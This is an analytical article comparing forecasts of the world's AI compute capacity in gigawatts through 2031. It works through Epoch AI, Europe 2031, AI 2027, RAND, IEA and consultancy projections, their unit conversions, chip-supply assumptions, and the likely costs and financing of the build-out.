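# How many gigawatts of AI compute the world could have by 2031, and what the projections assume about physical inputs

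## What a gigawatt of AI compute measures

AI compute capacity is the world's total stock of working AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. Forecasters increasingly measure this stock by the electrical power needed to run it, in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts. For comparison, New York State draws about 31 GW at its peak, the Netherlands 19 GW and New Zealand 7 GW, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

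Projections of AI compute in gigawatts vary widely. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario study about Europe's future in AI, projects 373 GW by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, while energy agencies and market analysts expect far less. Some of the difference comes from disagreement about the future, and some from forecasters using "GW" for different quantities, which can differ by a factor of two or more for the same chips.

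### Why power became the unit

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity because one type of chip can have several times the computing power of another. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of Google's TPU processors shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Chip companies also do not consistently disclose their sales.

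Power is easier to find out. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, and *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from Epoch AI, uses such disclosures, where they exist, to estimate how much computing power each of five leading developers has. For individual sites, Epoch AI works from satellite images and permits. Power is also what a developer has to request from a utility, and Europe 2031 uses gigawatts partly because governments have to plan data centres together with energy supply and the grid.

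### From the chip to the grid connection

A single data centre has several power figures, depending on which equipment is counted. Chip power, the narrowest, is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's thermal design power (TDP), which is roughly the most it can draw continuously. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. Facility power is what the whole building needs, including cooling and electrical losses.

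Epoch AI worked out the ratios for a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers running flat out. For every watt that goes to the AI chips, the server as a whole draws 1.53 watts. Switches and management computers outside the servers raise this by a factor of 1.14, to 1.74 watts of IT power. Cooling, lighting and losses raise it by a further 1.4:

facility power = chip power × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 2.44 × chip power

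AI chips account for only about 40% of the power a facility needs. This estimate is based largely on Nvidia's specifications for one product line, and real sites vary.

The factor of 1.4 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by IT power, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. PUE normally refers to an average over a year, but Epoch's 1.4 describes a site at peak load. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) modelled an annual average of 1.145 for American facilities that serve AI equipment. Operators need the peak ratio to size the power supply, but the annual average is the right one for estimating a year's electricity use and cost, which the peak ratio would overstate.

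The capacity reported for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose chips Anthropic uses, depends on what is counted. Epoch AI lists the campus at 910 megawatts (0.91 GW) of IT power from March 2026, while a summary of Epoch's findings gives it about 1.1 GW of power capacity.

A data centre's size can also be measured by its grid interconnection capacity, which is the maximum power it asks the grid operator to reserve for it, including design margins. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of this reserved capacity on average, though they warn that good records are lacking.

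### Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A gigawatt is a rate of use. Electricity forecasts usually give an amount of energy instead, in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running without a break uses 8.76 TWh. Real equipment idles some of the time, which is why the conversion also needs a load factor, the average power draw as a share of the maximum:

energy per year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × load factor

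At full load, 373 GW would use about 3,270 TWh a year. At a load factor of 70%, it would use about 2,290 TWh. Energy forecasts for all the world's data centres in 2030 include a figure of 1,000 TWh a year. Dividing that by 8.76 gives an average draw of 114 GW, which would require about 163 GW of capacity at the same 70% load factor.

| Load factor | Energy used by 373 GW in a year | Capacity behind 1,000 TWh a year |
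|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,270 TWh | 114 GW |
| 70% | 2,290 TWh | 163 GW |
| 50% | 1,630 TWh | 228 GW |

The 70% is a working assumption, and the American evidence suggests a lower figure. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capability on average, but that by 2030 inference servers, which answer users' requests, run at only 20% because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours. Inference takes about four fifths of AI server power in their 2030 case, so average utilisation is 32%. An idle server still draws about 20% of its rated power. If a busy one draws all of it, the average is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.2, or 46% of rated power. In their variant with busier inference servers and higher idle power, the average is 58%.

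Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these inputs rest mostly on conversations with industry experts, and they may be too low for the present. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply is tight and that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% in 2026. Companies that pay more for scarce chips have a strong incentive to keep them busy. A range of 50% to 70% seems fair, and the choice within it can change any conversion by up to 40%.

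The laboratory's central projection is that all American data centres together will use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030, an average of 74 GW. The laboratory assumes that they use 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, so it converts this to 148 GW of interconnection capacity, which is twice the average power for the same computers.

### Stock, yearly additions and other data centres

McKinsey's *Data center demands* uses the consulting firm's market model to estimate demand for data-centre capacity in 2025 at 82 GW. Of this, 44 GW serves AI, including 13 GW that was new that year, and 38 GW serves everything else, such as websites, company databases and ordinary cloud services. Only the 44 GW figure is comparable with a projection of total AI capacity, though a headline about the data-centre boom could use any of the four.

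The stock of AI capacity and the annual additions to it also grow at different rates. If the world added 13 GW every year, additions would not grow, but the stock would rise from 44 GW to 109 GW in five years. Growth rates, like totals, therefore need to be labelled as stock or additions. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that computing power has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, but that rate is for the chips sold in each quarter, not for all the chips in use.

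Most energy forecasts cover data centres of every kind. In the Berkeley projection for 2030, AI servers use 55% of all data-centre electricity, before counting their share of the cooling. The 163 GW in the conversion above also covers the whole industry, so the AI part must be smaller.

### How much capacity existed at the start of 2026

Three estimates of AI capacity for about the same date are 10, 30 and 44 GW. The first two come from the same organisation, eight days apart, and are consistent with each other.

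Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that piece to 8 January 2026. Those chips would draw over 10 GW, counting chip power alone. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW, published on 16 January, measures facility power. It is 2.5 times the rated power of all chips sold by the five largest makers up to the end of 2025. Dividing 30 by 2.5 gives 12 GW of chip power, close to the earlier figure. The remaining difference probably comes from the last quarter of 2025, for which Epoch AI extrapolated part of the sales.

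Europe 2031 starts from the 30 GW figure, which assumes that every chip runs at full power at once. This never happens, and the figure also includes chips not yet installed in a data centre. Epoch AI later estimated that the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. In proportion, about 24 or 18 GW would be in operation, perhaps slightly more because the chips already installed were older and used more power for the same work. The overhead is also uncertain. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* describes facility power as roughly twice chip power, which would by itself reduce the 30 GW to 24 GW. The same database does not subtract retired chips, though few chips in such a young stock can have been retired. It also omits small manufacturers, which lowers the total,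 but Epoch does not expect this to change the result meaningfully.

The 44 GW figure comes from McKinsey, which published it in April 2025 as modelled demand in a "continued momentum" scenario, drawing on market research and Nvidia's presentations to investors. McKinsey does not specify in its chart whether the figure is IT power or facility power. If it is IT power, it is double Epoch's comparable figure of about 21 GW. An earlier projection in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had AI data centres reaching about 21 GW of total power capacity in 2025. The chip count is the best starting point of these because it is based on actual sales, mostly reported by the sellers. It is best read as the power that the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need, with perhaps 18 to 30 GW of that in place at that date.

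Epoch has not published a later figure as precise as the 30 GW. Its most recent statement in gigawatts is from July 2026, when *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) said that AI uses "tens of gigawatts", still with New York State as the comparison. The total must have been higher than 30 GW by then. At the current growth rate assumed in Europe 2031, a factor of 2.2 a year, 30 GW in January becomes about 45 GW by midsummer.

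Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that Epoch counted more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, with the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies about 44 million worldwide, which may be an overestimate because the list includes sites still under construction. As a check, if the stock had kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would have grown from 20 million to about 38 million in seven months.

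### Why gigawatts are a poor measure of computing power

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for comparing different chips. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e.

The computing power supported by each gigawatt, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), is rising quickly. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 0.1, 0.4 and 1.7 million H100e. That is 0.5 million H100e per gigawatt in 2023, 0.67 million in 2024 and 0.89 million in 2025. The inputs are heavily rounded, but the rise of about a third a year is in line with the 40% annual improvement in energy efficiency given in Epoch AI's *AI energy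 use*. Records for the largest single site imply a similar improvement. Record IT power has doubled every ten months and record computing power every seven, so they have grown 2.3 and 3.3 times a year, and computing power per watt has risen by about 40% a year.

If the 40% annual improvement held for five years, a gigawatt of new chips in 2031 would do about five times the work of a gigawatt of new chips in 2026. A projection in gigawatts would then greatly understate the growth in computing. Two forecasts with the same number of gigawatts can also imply very different amounts of AI compute if they are based on different chips.

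Gigawatts distort comparisons between countries because not every country can buy the same chips. Chinese companies owned 11.5% of AI compute measured in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's calculation from Epoch's data. Measured in H100e, their share at the end of 2025 was just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Together, these shares imply that a gigawatt of Chinese-owned chips performs about 40% as many operations as a gigawatt elsewhere. Comparing two data centres gives nearly the same ratio. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 150 megawatts of IT power in February 2026, or 16% of the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in operation. Its computing capacity is 7% of Colossus 2's, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

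The 5% figure understates the computing China can use because it excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100e through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Its later work uses customs records to track where chips ended up rather than who owns them, and gives China about 10% of AI compute since 2022. Gigawatts distort the comparison between the United States and Europe less, because both buy the same hardware and their relative shares are therefore similar in gigawatts and in H100e. Europe 2031 gives this as its second reason for using gigawatts.

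H100e also has a weakness. It counts the operations listed on chips' specification sheets and ignores memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well chips run models for users. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an Epoch index that includes these factors, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. So even H100e understates how much the newest chips add for a company that uses its chips mostly to run agents.

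## Projections from chip supply, which reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031

The highest projections of AI capacity start from the number of AI chips that factories can make. Forecasters estimate the world's production for each year, add up the years, and multiply the total by the power each chip needs. They treat electricity as a result of the calculation, assuming that every chip sold will have a building and a power supply.

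This method works if chips are the scarcest input, and in 2026 there is good evidence that they are. Rental prices have risen, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. It can afford this because its revenue grew from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI plans to go from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Europe 2031 argues that with buyers like these waiting, chipmakers already produce close to as many chips as they can, regardless of where the chips end up.

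Construction times are another reason to base projections on chip supply. The chip researcher Dylan Patel, whose argument Longport summarises, says a data centre takes much less time to build than a chip factory, so when demand rises suddenly, chips run short first. He thinks the tightest constraint in the near term is clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and expects some shortage of them to last until 2030. Later the limit may be the machines inside, above all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips and that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

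Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concludes from the latest outlook of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, that the real bottleneck is the power grid rather than chip supply. If that is right, a projection from chip supply gives an upper limit, since companies will not keep buying chips that they cannot power.

### The AI 2027 forecast, step by step

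Europe 2031 draws heavily on an earlier forecast, Dean (2025), in the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027. AI 2027 is a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. Dean's calculation of chip supply is largely separate from the story. It splits the growth in the world's yearly output of computing power into two parts, the performance of a given area of chip and the total area that factories produce:

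growth in output = 1.35 (performance per area) × 1.65 (area produced) ≈ 2.25 times a year

Dean took the 1.35 from Epoch AI's estimate of the historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's product plans. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Dean expected the Rubin chip, which would be in wide use by 2027, to perform six times as many. But a Rubin chip contains 2.4 times as much silicon, so the gain per unit of area is only 2.5 times. Over three years, that is about 1.35 times a year, which matches the trend.

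To arrive at the 1.65, Dean looked at three stages of production. The first is making wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had plenty of room to make more AI chips. In 2023 they took up at most 3% of its two most advanced families of production lines. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need only about 40% of that capacity by 2027.

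Supply was tighter at the other two stages. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one AI chip, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory beside the processor. Capacity for both had grown 2.5 times in 2024, but the main suppliers planned to expand it only about 1.6 times a year after that. Dean guessed that they would beat their plans and double capacity every year, then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because each new generation is harder to make. The result, 1.65 times a year, is close to the suppliers' plans.

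| Year | Chip area produced, in H100-sized chips | Computing power produced | Total stock at year end | Power per new H100e | Power for the total stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 5 million H100e | 8.5 million H100e | 1,000 W | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 9 million | 11 million H100e | 18 million H100e | 750 W | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 16 million | 25 million H100e | 40 million H100e | 700 W | 29 GW |
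| 2027 | 25 million | 60 million H100e | 100 million H100e | 550 W | 62 GW |

In the last row, which covers 2027, factories produce enough chip area for 25 million H100s. Each unit of area performs 2.4 times as well as in an H100, which makes 60 million H100e. At 550 watts each, these need 33 GW. Adding the 29 GW from the year before brings the total to 62 GW.

Europe 2031 states that this forecast does not presuppose AI 2027's predictions about AI progress. That is almost true, but Dean raised the performance of the average chip in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100, on the assumption that AI would by then be helping to design chips. The adjustment adds about 9% to that year's output.

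Dean makes only a rough check of the result against the electricity supply. About 50 of the 62 GW would be in the United States, where they would take up around 3.5% of all generating capacity. That share looks modest, but the comparison doesn't consider whether the capacity is spare or close enough to the data centres to supply them.

### How the forecast gets from 62 to 435 gigawatts

Dean's written forecast ends in 2027, but the spreadsheet behind it continues, reaching 435 GW by 2030 according to Europe 2031. This is hard to reconcile with the text, in which Dean expects annual growth in chip production to slow after 2027, from 1.65 times to around 1.25 times. By then, AI would be using so much of TSMC's capacity that the supply of wafers would limit production.

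With such a slowdown, if additions grew by 1.25 times a year from the 33 GW added in 2027, they would reach 41 GW in 2028, 52 GW in 2029 and 64 GW in 2030, bringing the total in 2030 to about 220 GW. This assumes that power per unit of chip area stays constant, but it has been rising. Dean's long-run trends imply that it grows by 1.07 times a year, because performance per area improves by 1.35 times a year and energy efficiency by only 1.26. In the table above, the growth for 2026 and 2027 is nearer 1.2 times a year.

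| Yearly growth in the power of newly made chips | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (area only) | 103 GW | 155 GW | 219 GW | 300 GW |
| 1.34 (power per area up 1.07) | 106 GW | 165 GW | 245 GW | 351 GW |
| 1.50 (power per area up 1.2) | 112 GW | 186 GW | 297 GW | 464 GW |
| 1.83 (what 435 GW requires) | 122 GW | 233 GW | 435 GW | – |

These figures are slightly high because they ignore chips that wear out. Even so, Dean's stated slowdown leads to only 220 to 300 GW in 2030. To reach 435 GW, additions would have to grow 1.83-fold each year, which is about the rate before the slowdown (1.65 times 1.07 is 1.77, and 1.65 times 1.2 is 1.98). The spreadsheet probably extends the mid-2020s boom to 2030. The 435 GW figure therefore assumes that the wafer limit never arrives, which Dean argues against in the text.

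### Europe 2031 and its slower path

Europe 2031, published in June 2026, also considers 435 GW too high. It projects that supply chain shortages, mainly of EUV machines, will slow growth from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. It arrives at 373 GW and checks this figure against what the world's EUV machines could produce.

An earlier draft shows where the 373 comes from. In it, Europe 2031 took a figure of 300 GW for 2030 from an update that the AI Futures Project had not yet published, and extended it by one year with a logistic curve. A logistic curve is S-shaped: growth is almost exponential at first and then weakens as the total approaches a ceiling. In symbols, with S for the stock, K for the ceiling and r for the initial growth rate:

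growth per year = r × S × (1 − S/K)

The published version omits the 300 GW and the curve, but its total for 2031 is the same. A logistic curve that passes through 30 GW at the end of 2025, 300 GW at the end of 2030 and 373 GW a year later levels off at about 520 GW. Using this curve therefore means assuming that by 2031 the world is well past the point when it adds capacity fastest. The choice of curve makes little difference over the one year after 2030, so the 2031 total depends almost entirely on the 300 GW figure.

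Both forecasts use a growth factor of 1.25, but Dean applies it to the number of chips made each year, while Europe 2031 must be applying it to the total stock, since 373 GW is 1.24 times 300 GW. Applying it to the stock implies a much sharper slowdown. If yearly production kept growing by 1.25 times from Dean's level in 2027, the stock would still be growing by about 1.4 times a year in 2030. In Europe 2031's last year the world adds 73 GW, only about twice what it adds in 2026 if the current rate of 2.2 holds.

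Despite this difference, 373 GW falls within the range of 300 to 464 GW that Dean's slowdown gives for the end of 2031. The agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but it is not independent support, because both forecasts are based on the same group's work.

### RAND's extrapolation

RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a similar total with a simpler method in *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, 2025). According to the ITU report's summary of the results, AI data centres would need about 21 GW in 2025, 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030.

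The researchers extended the growth in chip supply into the future. Capacity grows 1.8 times a year as it rises from 21 to 68 GW over two years, then 1.7 times a year as it rises from 68 to 327 GW over three, so growth hardly slows. The figures hold only if the supply of AI chips continues to grow exponentially, a condition that TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* repeats but many retellings omit. One more year at the same rate would bring the total to about 550 GW in 2031, far above Europe 2031's figure.

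RAND's projection of 327 GW for 2030 is close to the AI Futures Project's 300 GW, but the two follow different paths. RAND's starts lower and grows at a steady rate, while the AI Futures Project's update starts higher, after faster growth in 2025, and then slows down. The two projections would diverge quickly after 2030.

### What AI 2040 adds

The AI Futures Project released its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it does not directly provide the promised update. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The project also published an accompanying supplement on compute, and the main scenario gives some indication of the world's total AI compute before the agreement takes effect.

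In 2029, the first year of the agreement, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute has to account for its chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary by a Japanese consultancy, gives this threshold as about 2,800 H100e. That implies a world total of about 280 million H100e, nearly three times what Dean expected for the end of 2027.

Converting this to gigawatts requires an assumption about efficiency. OpenAI's data centres held about 0.89 million H100e per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If that ratio improves by 26% to 40% a year, 280 million H100e would need roughly 100 to 140 GW in mid-2029. The logistic curve to 373 GW is at about 180 GW by then. The inputs are too rough to prove that the two figures conflict, but they give no reason to expect more than 300 GW in 2030.

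The scenario's later figures are not useful for forecasting 2031. Hamamoto reports that the world total reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034, more than 200 times the 2029 figure. By then, robots have begun to build much of the economy and world output is growing by about half in a single year.

### How the projections have done so far

Enough time has passed to compare the first years of these projections with what companies bought and built. Dean's forecast is the easiest to check because it gives figures for every year.

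| | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 7 million |
| Growth in yearly output, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | 30 GW for all chips sold, perhaps 18 to 24 GW running |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 38 to 44 million already by July |
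| Spending in 2026 | $600 billion | approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year |

Dean's forecast of computing power was close for 2025, but partly by luck, because it started too high and assumed too little growth. Dean expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. By the middle of 2026 the world had about as much computing power as Dean expected for the end of the year, so the forecast now looks too cautious.

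Dean's power figure was too low by about half because of how it converted chips to gigawatts. Dean's 15 GW for 18 million H100e comes to about 830 watts each, while Epoch AI's 30 GW for 20 million comes to 1,500 watts each. Epoch AI's figure is for facility power. The table labels Dean's figure as data-centre power, but it is between the power used by the chips alone and the power used by the servers that contain them.

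Calculating power on Epoch AI's basis would raise the estimate for Dean's 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 from 62 GW to about 110 GW, and the 2030 estimate from 435 GW to nearly 800 GW. If the AI Futures Project's newer figure of 300 GW includes facility power, as Europe 2031's starting figure does, it may be a much larger cut than the drop from 435 GW suggests.

RAND's projection of 21 GW for 2025 was also low if all the chips sold are counted, but about right if only those in operation are. The world could reach the 68 GW that RAND projected for 2027 early. If capacity grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, the 30 GW at the start of 2026 would become 66 GW by the end of the year.

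Europe 2031 is too recent to test properly, but its current growth rate fits the other evidence. Computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt rose by about a third. Dividing 3 by 1.33 implies that gigawatts grew about 2.25 times, close to the 2.2 that Europe 2031 uses. The rest of its projection requires growth to slow soon, to an average of 1.46 times a year between the end of 2026, at 66 GW, and four years later, at 300 GW.

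Forecasts based on chip supply have so far been too low, which counts in favour of the method. But they were roughly right about years when packaging and memory could still expand quickly and wafers were plentiful. The wafer limit, which determines whether capacity in 2031 is closer to 300 or 550 GW, has not yet been tested.

### What the path would cost

Going from 30 to 373 GW means adding 343 GW in six years. The cost of a gigawatt varies with what the estimate includes.

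Colossus, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists as the most powerful AI supercomputer of March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware for 300 megawatts, or $23 billion per gigawatt. That figure excludes the building and the power supply. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, models a rapid build-out in the United States. In its most aggressive case, $2.35 trillion of spending by 2030 adds 83.7 GW, or $28 billion per gigawatt.

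Actual spending implies the same cost per gigawatt. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and 2.2-fold growth in capacity would add 36 GW, so each gigawatt costs about $28 billion. The match is weak evidence, though, because companies also pay in advance for sites that will open later.

McKinsey projects a higher figure, $6.7 trillion of investment in data centres of all kinds by 2030. It expects AI capacity to grow to 3.5 times its 2025 level of 44 GW and to make up about 70% of all data-centre capacity. That implies a total capacity of roughly 220 GW, 138 GW more than in 2025, and investment of $49 billion per added gigawatt.

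| Basis | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 343 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, hardware only | $23 billion | $8 trillion |
| CSIS, most aggressive American case | $28 billion | $10 trillion |
| World AI spending in 2026 | $28 billion | $10 trillion |
| McKinsey, all data centres | $49 billion | $17 trillion |

Computing gets cheaper every year mostly because each gigawatt does more computation, so today's price per gigawatt is a reasonable approximation for 2031. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had grown 1.9 times a year and their power needs 2.0 times, so the cost per gigawatt hardly changed. If those trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, or about $22 billion per gigawatt.

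At $30 billion per gigawatt, a round figure near the middle of these estimates, the projected growth would cost a little over $10 trillion, or an average of $1.7 trillion a year. Replacing old chips could add to this. Dean assumes that chips remain usable for about four years, in which case almost all the capacity in place at the end of 2027, perhaps 100 GW, would need new chips by the end of 2031. Replacing that capacity at the full $30 billion per gigawatt would cost another $3 trillion, but the actual cost would be lower because the buildings and grid connections would still be there.

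The IEA outlook that Morales describes expects $4 trillion of spending on data centres by 2030, while the path to 300 GW in that year would cost about $8 trillion for AI alone.

### Who would pay

Most of the money now comes from a few very large companies. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the IEA expects that to rise by another 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Five of them together invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Epoch AI notes that this investment already uses up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the build-out, so they will have to fund further growth through borrowing, outside investors or higher revenue.

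Epoch AI argues from this that continued scaling would require an economic transformation. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If together they have 20% now and their computing power grows a third faster than the world's, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling computing power every year, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring spending to $16 trillion in 2031, which is impossible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

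The path to 373 GW already includes a slowdown, so it requires a far smaller investment boom than the one Epoch AI's argument concerns. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 73 GW added in the final year would cost about $2.2 trillion. That is roughly 2% of the world's current output, compared with almost 1% being spent now. Spending would need to grow by about 17% a year from its 2026 level, down from around 70% a year recently.

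If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year and each gigawatt cost $30 billion, the world would add about 33 GW every year and reach 230 GW by the end of 2031. At McKinsey's higher cost per gigawatt, it would reach about 150 GW. These figures help show how much of the projected growth depends on investors' willingness to spend more than they already do.

The harder question is whether customers will pay enough to justify the investment. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the price of a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that this matches what customers pay on contracts of three to six months when chips are scarce. Contracts of five years or more bring in about $10 to $20 billion a year per gigawatt.

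At those long-term prices, users would pay between $3.7 and $7.5 trillion a year for 373 GW, roughly 3% to 7% of the world's current output. Older chips would rent for less, and companies such as Google and Meta would cover part of the cost from their existing businesses, because they also use AI chips to choose advertisements and posts. Much of the rest would have to come from selling AI. Anthropic's annual revenue rate reportedly reached about $45 billion by May 2026, the amount Dean had projected for the leading company that year. Dean expected the leading company's revenue to triple again in 2027, to $140 billion. To pay for 373 GW, sales across the whole industry would have to keep growing quickly for several years after that.

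## Forecasts from energy agencies and market analysts, which come out lower

Energy agencies and consultancies expect much less growth than the chip-supply projections, which put AI capacity at 300 to 435 GW in 2030. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 1,000 TWh that year, an average draw of 114 GW, with AI accounting for about half. Much of the gap disappears when the forecasts are measured the same way. The remaining difference, a factor of nearly two, comes from different expectations of how many AI servers the world will make each year after 2026.

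### The case for starting from equipment and projects

Energy forecasters need to know how much computing equipment will actually run, because utilities have to build for it. They can also check their estimates against electricity use. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's April update, reports that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. This was in line with the IEA's projection, although one year is a short test.

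Server shipments also reflect shortages in the factories. High-bandwidth memory has been scarce since late 2025, and analysts whom Spencer and Singh cite estimate that its makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Forecasters who follow orders and deliveries will account for such a limit, which those who extend a growth trend may miss.

Morales reports that the IEA's November outlook counts 93 large data centres designed for AI ("AI factories"), with a projected capacity of about 50 GW, far below 300 GW. Since a data centre takes two to three years to build, this list should include many of the large sites that will open by 2028. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because companies can still start building in 2027 and finish by then.

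### The IEA's method and its four cases

The IEA's model starts from servers, as the chip-supply projections do. Analysts combine past server shipments with industry projections for the next five years, mainly from the market research firm Omdia. They then estimate how much electricity the servers use and add the electricity used for storage, networking and cooling.

The most important input is the number of AI chips, or accelerators. In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, yearly shipments grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. By 2030 the world adds around 20 GW of servers with these chips each year, not counting cooling or ordinary servers. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres more than triples to 465 TWh, while the total for all data centres roughly doubles to 950 TWh.

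The IEA's forecast also depends on a forecast of chip supply, but one with much slower growth than Dean's. Dean expected factories to increase the area of AI chips they produce by 65% a year until 2027.

Three other cases vary the assumptions. The figures below come mostly from IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of its 2025 report.

| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity use of all data centres |
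|---|---|---|
| Base | Industry projections for servers, limited by demand and supply | 945 TWh in 2030, about 1,200 TWh in 2035 |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, and shortages that ease over time | about 1,250 TWh in 2030, over 1,700 TWh in 2035 |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for services, but better chips, software and buildings | about 970 TWh in 2035 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment and local delays | levels off at about 700 TWh |

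These cases are not a probability range. Thomas Spencer, a lead author of the April update, told a conference in Eindhoven that Lift-Off was an unconstrained upper bound and less likely than the Base Case. According to IO+'s *The energy industry needs to understand more about compute* (2025), he also said that the High Efficiency Case had been "essentially impossible to calibrate" because the IEA lacked data on how fast chips and software would improve.

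In April 2026 the IEA left its Base Case almost unchanged. Investment and project lists had grown enough to support a higher forecast, but the IEA judged that shortages of equipment and money would offset that growth until 2030. For the same reason, it moved the near-term part of its Lift-Off case closer to the Base Case. It sees more room for a surprise after 2030, when new factories and power equipment should have eased the shortages.

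The November outlook is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies governments have adopted or announced (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). If AI's share is the same as in April, AI-focused data centres would use about 490 TWh, an average draw of 56 GW.

### Consultancies and market analysts

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* projects 156 GW of AI capacity by 2030 in its central scenario, out of roughly 220 GW in total. Its three scenarios add 78, 125 or 205 GW of AI capacity "between 2025 and 2030". Adding 125 GW gives 156 GW only if the starting point is 31 GW, which is McKinsey's 44 GW for 2025 minus the 13 GW added that year. From the same starting point, the low scenario reaches 109 GW and the high one 236 GW.

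Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) estimates that the computing AI models need is growing more than twice as fast as Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From that growth, the consultancy projects 200 GW of demand worldwide in 2030, half of it in the United States. It describes the US figure both as total demand and as new demand, which would differ by the capacity already in place.

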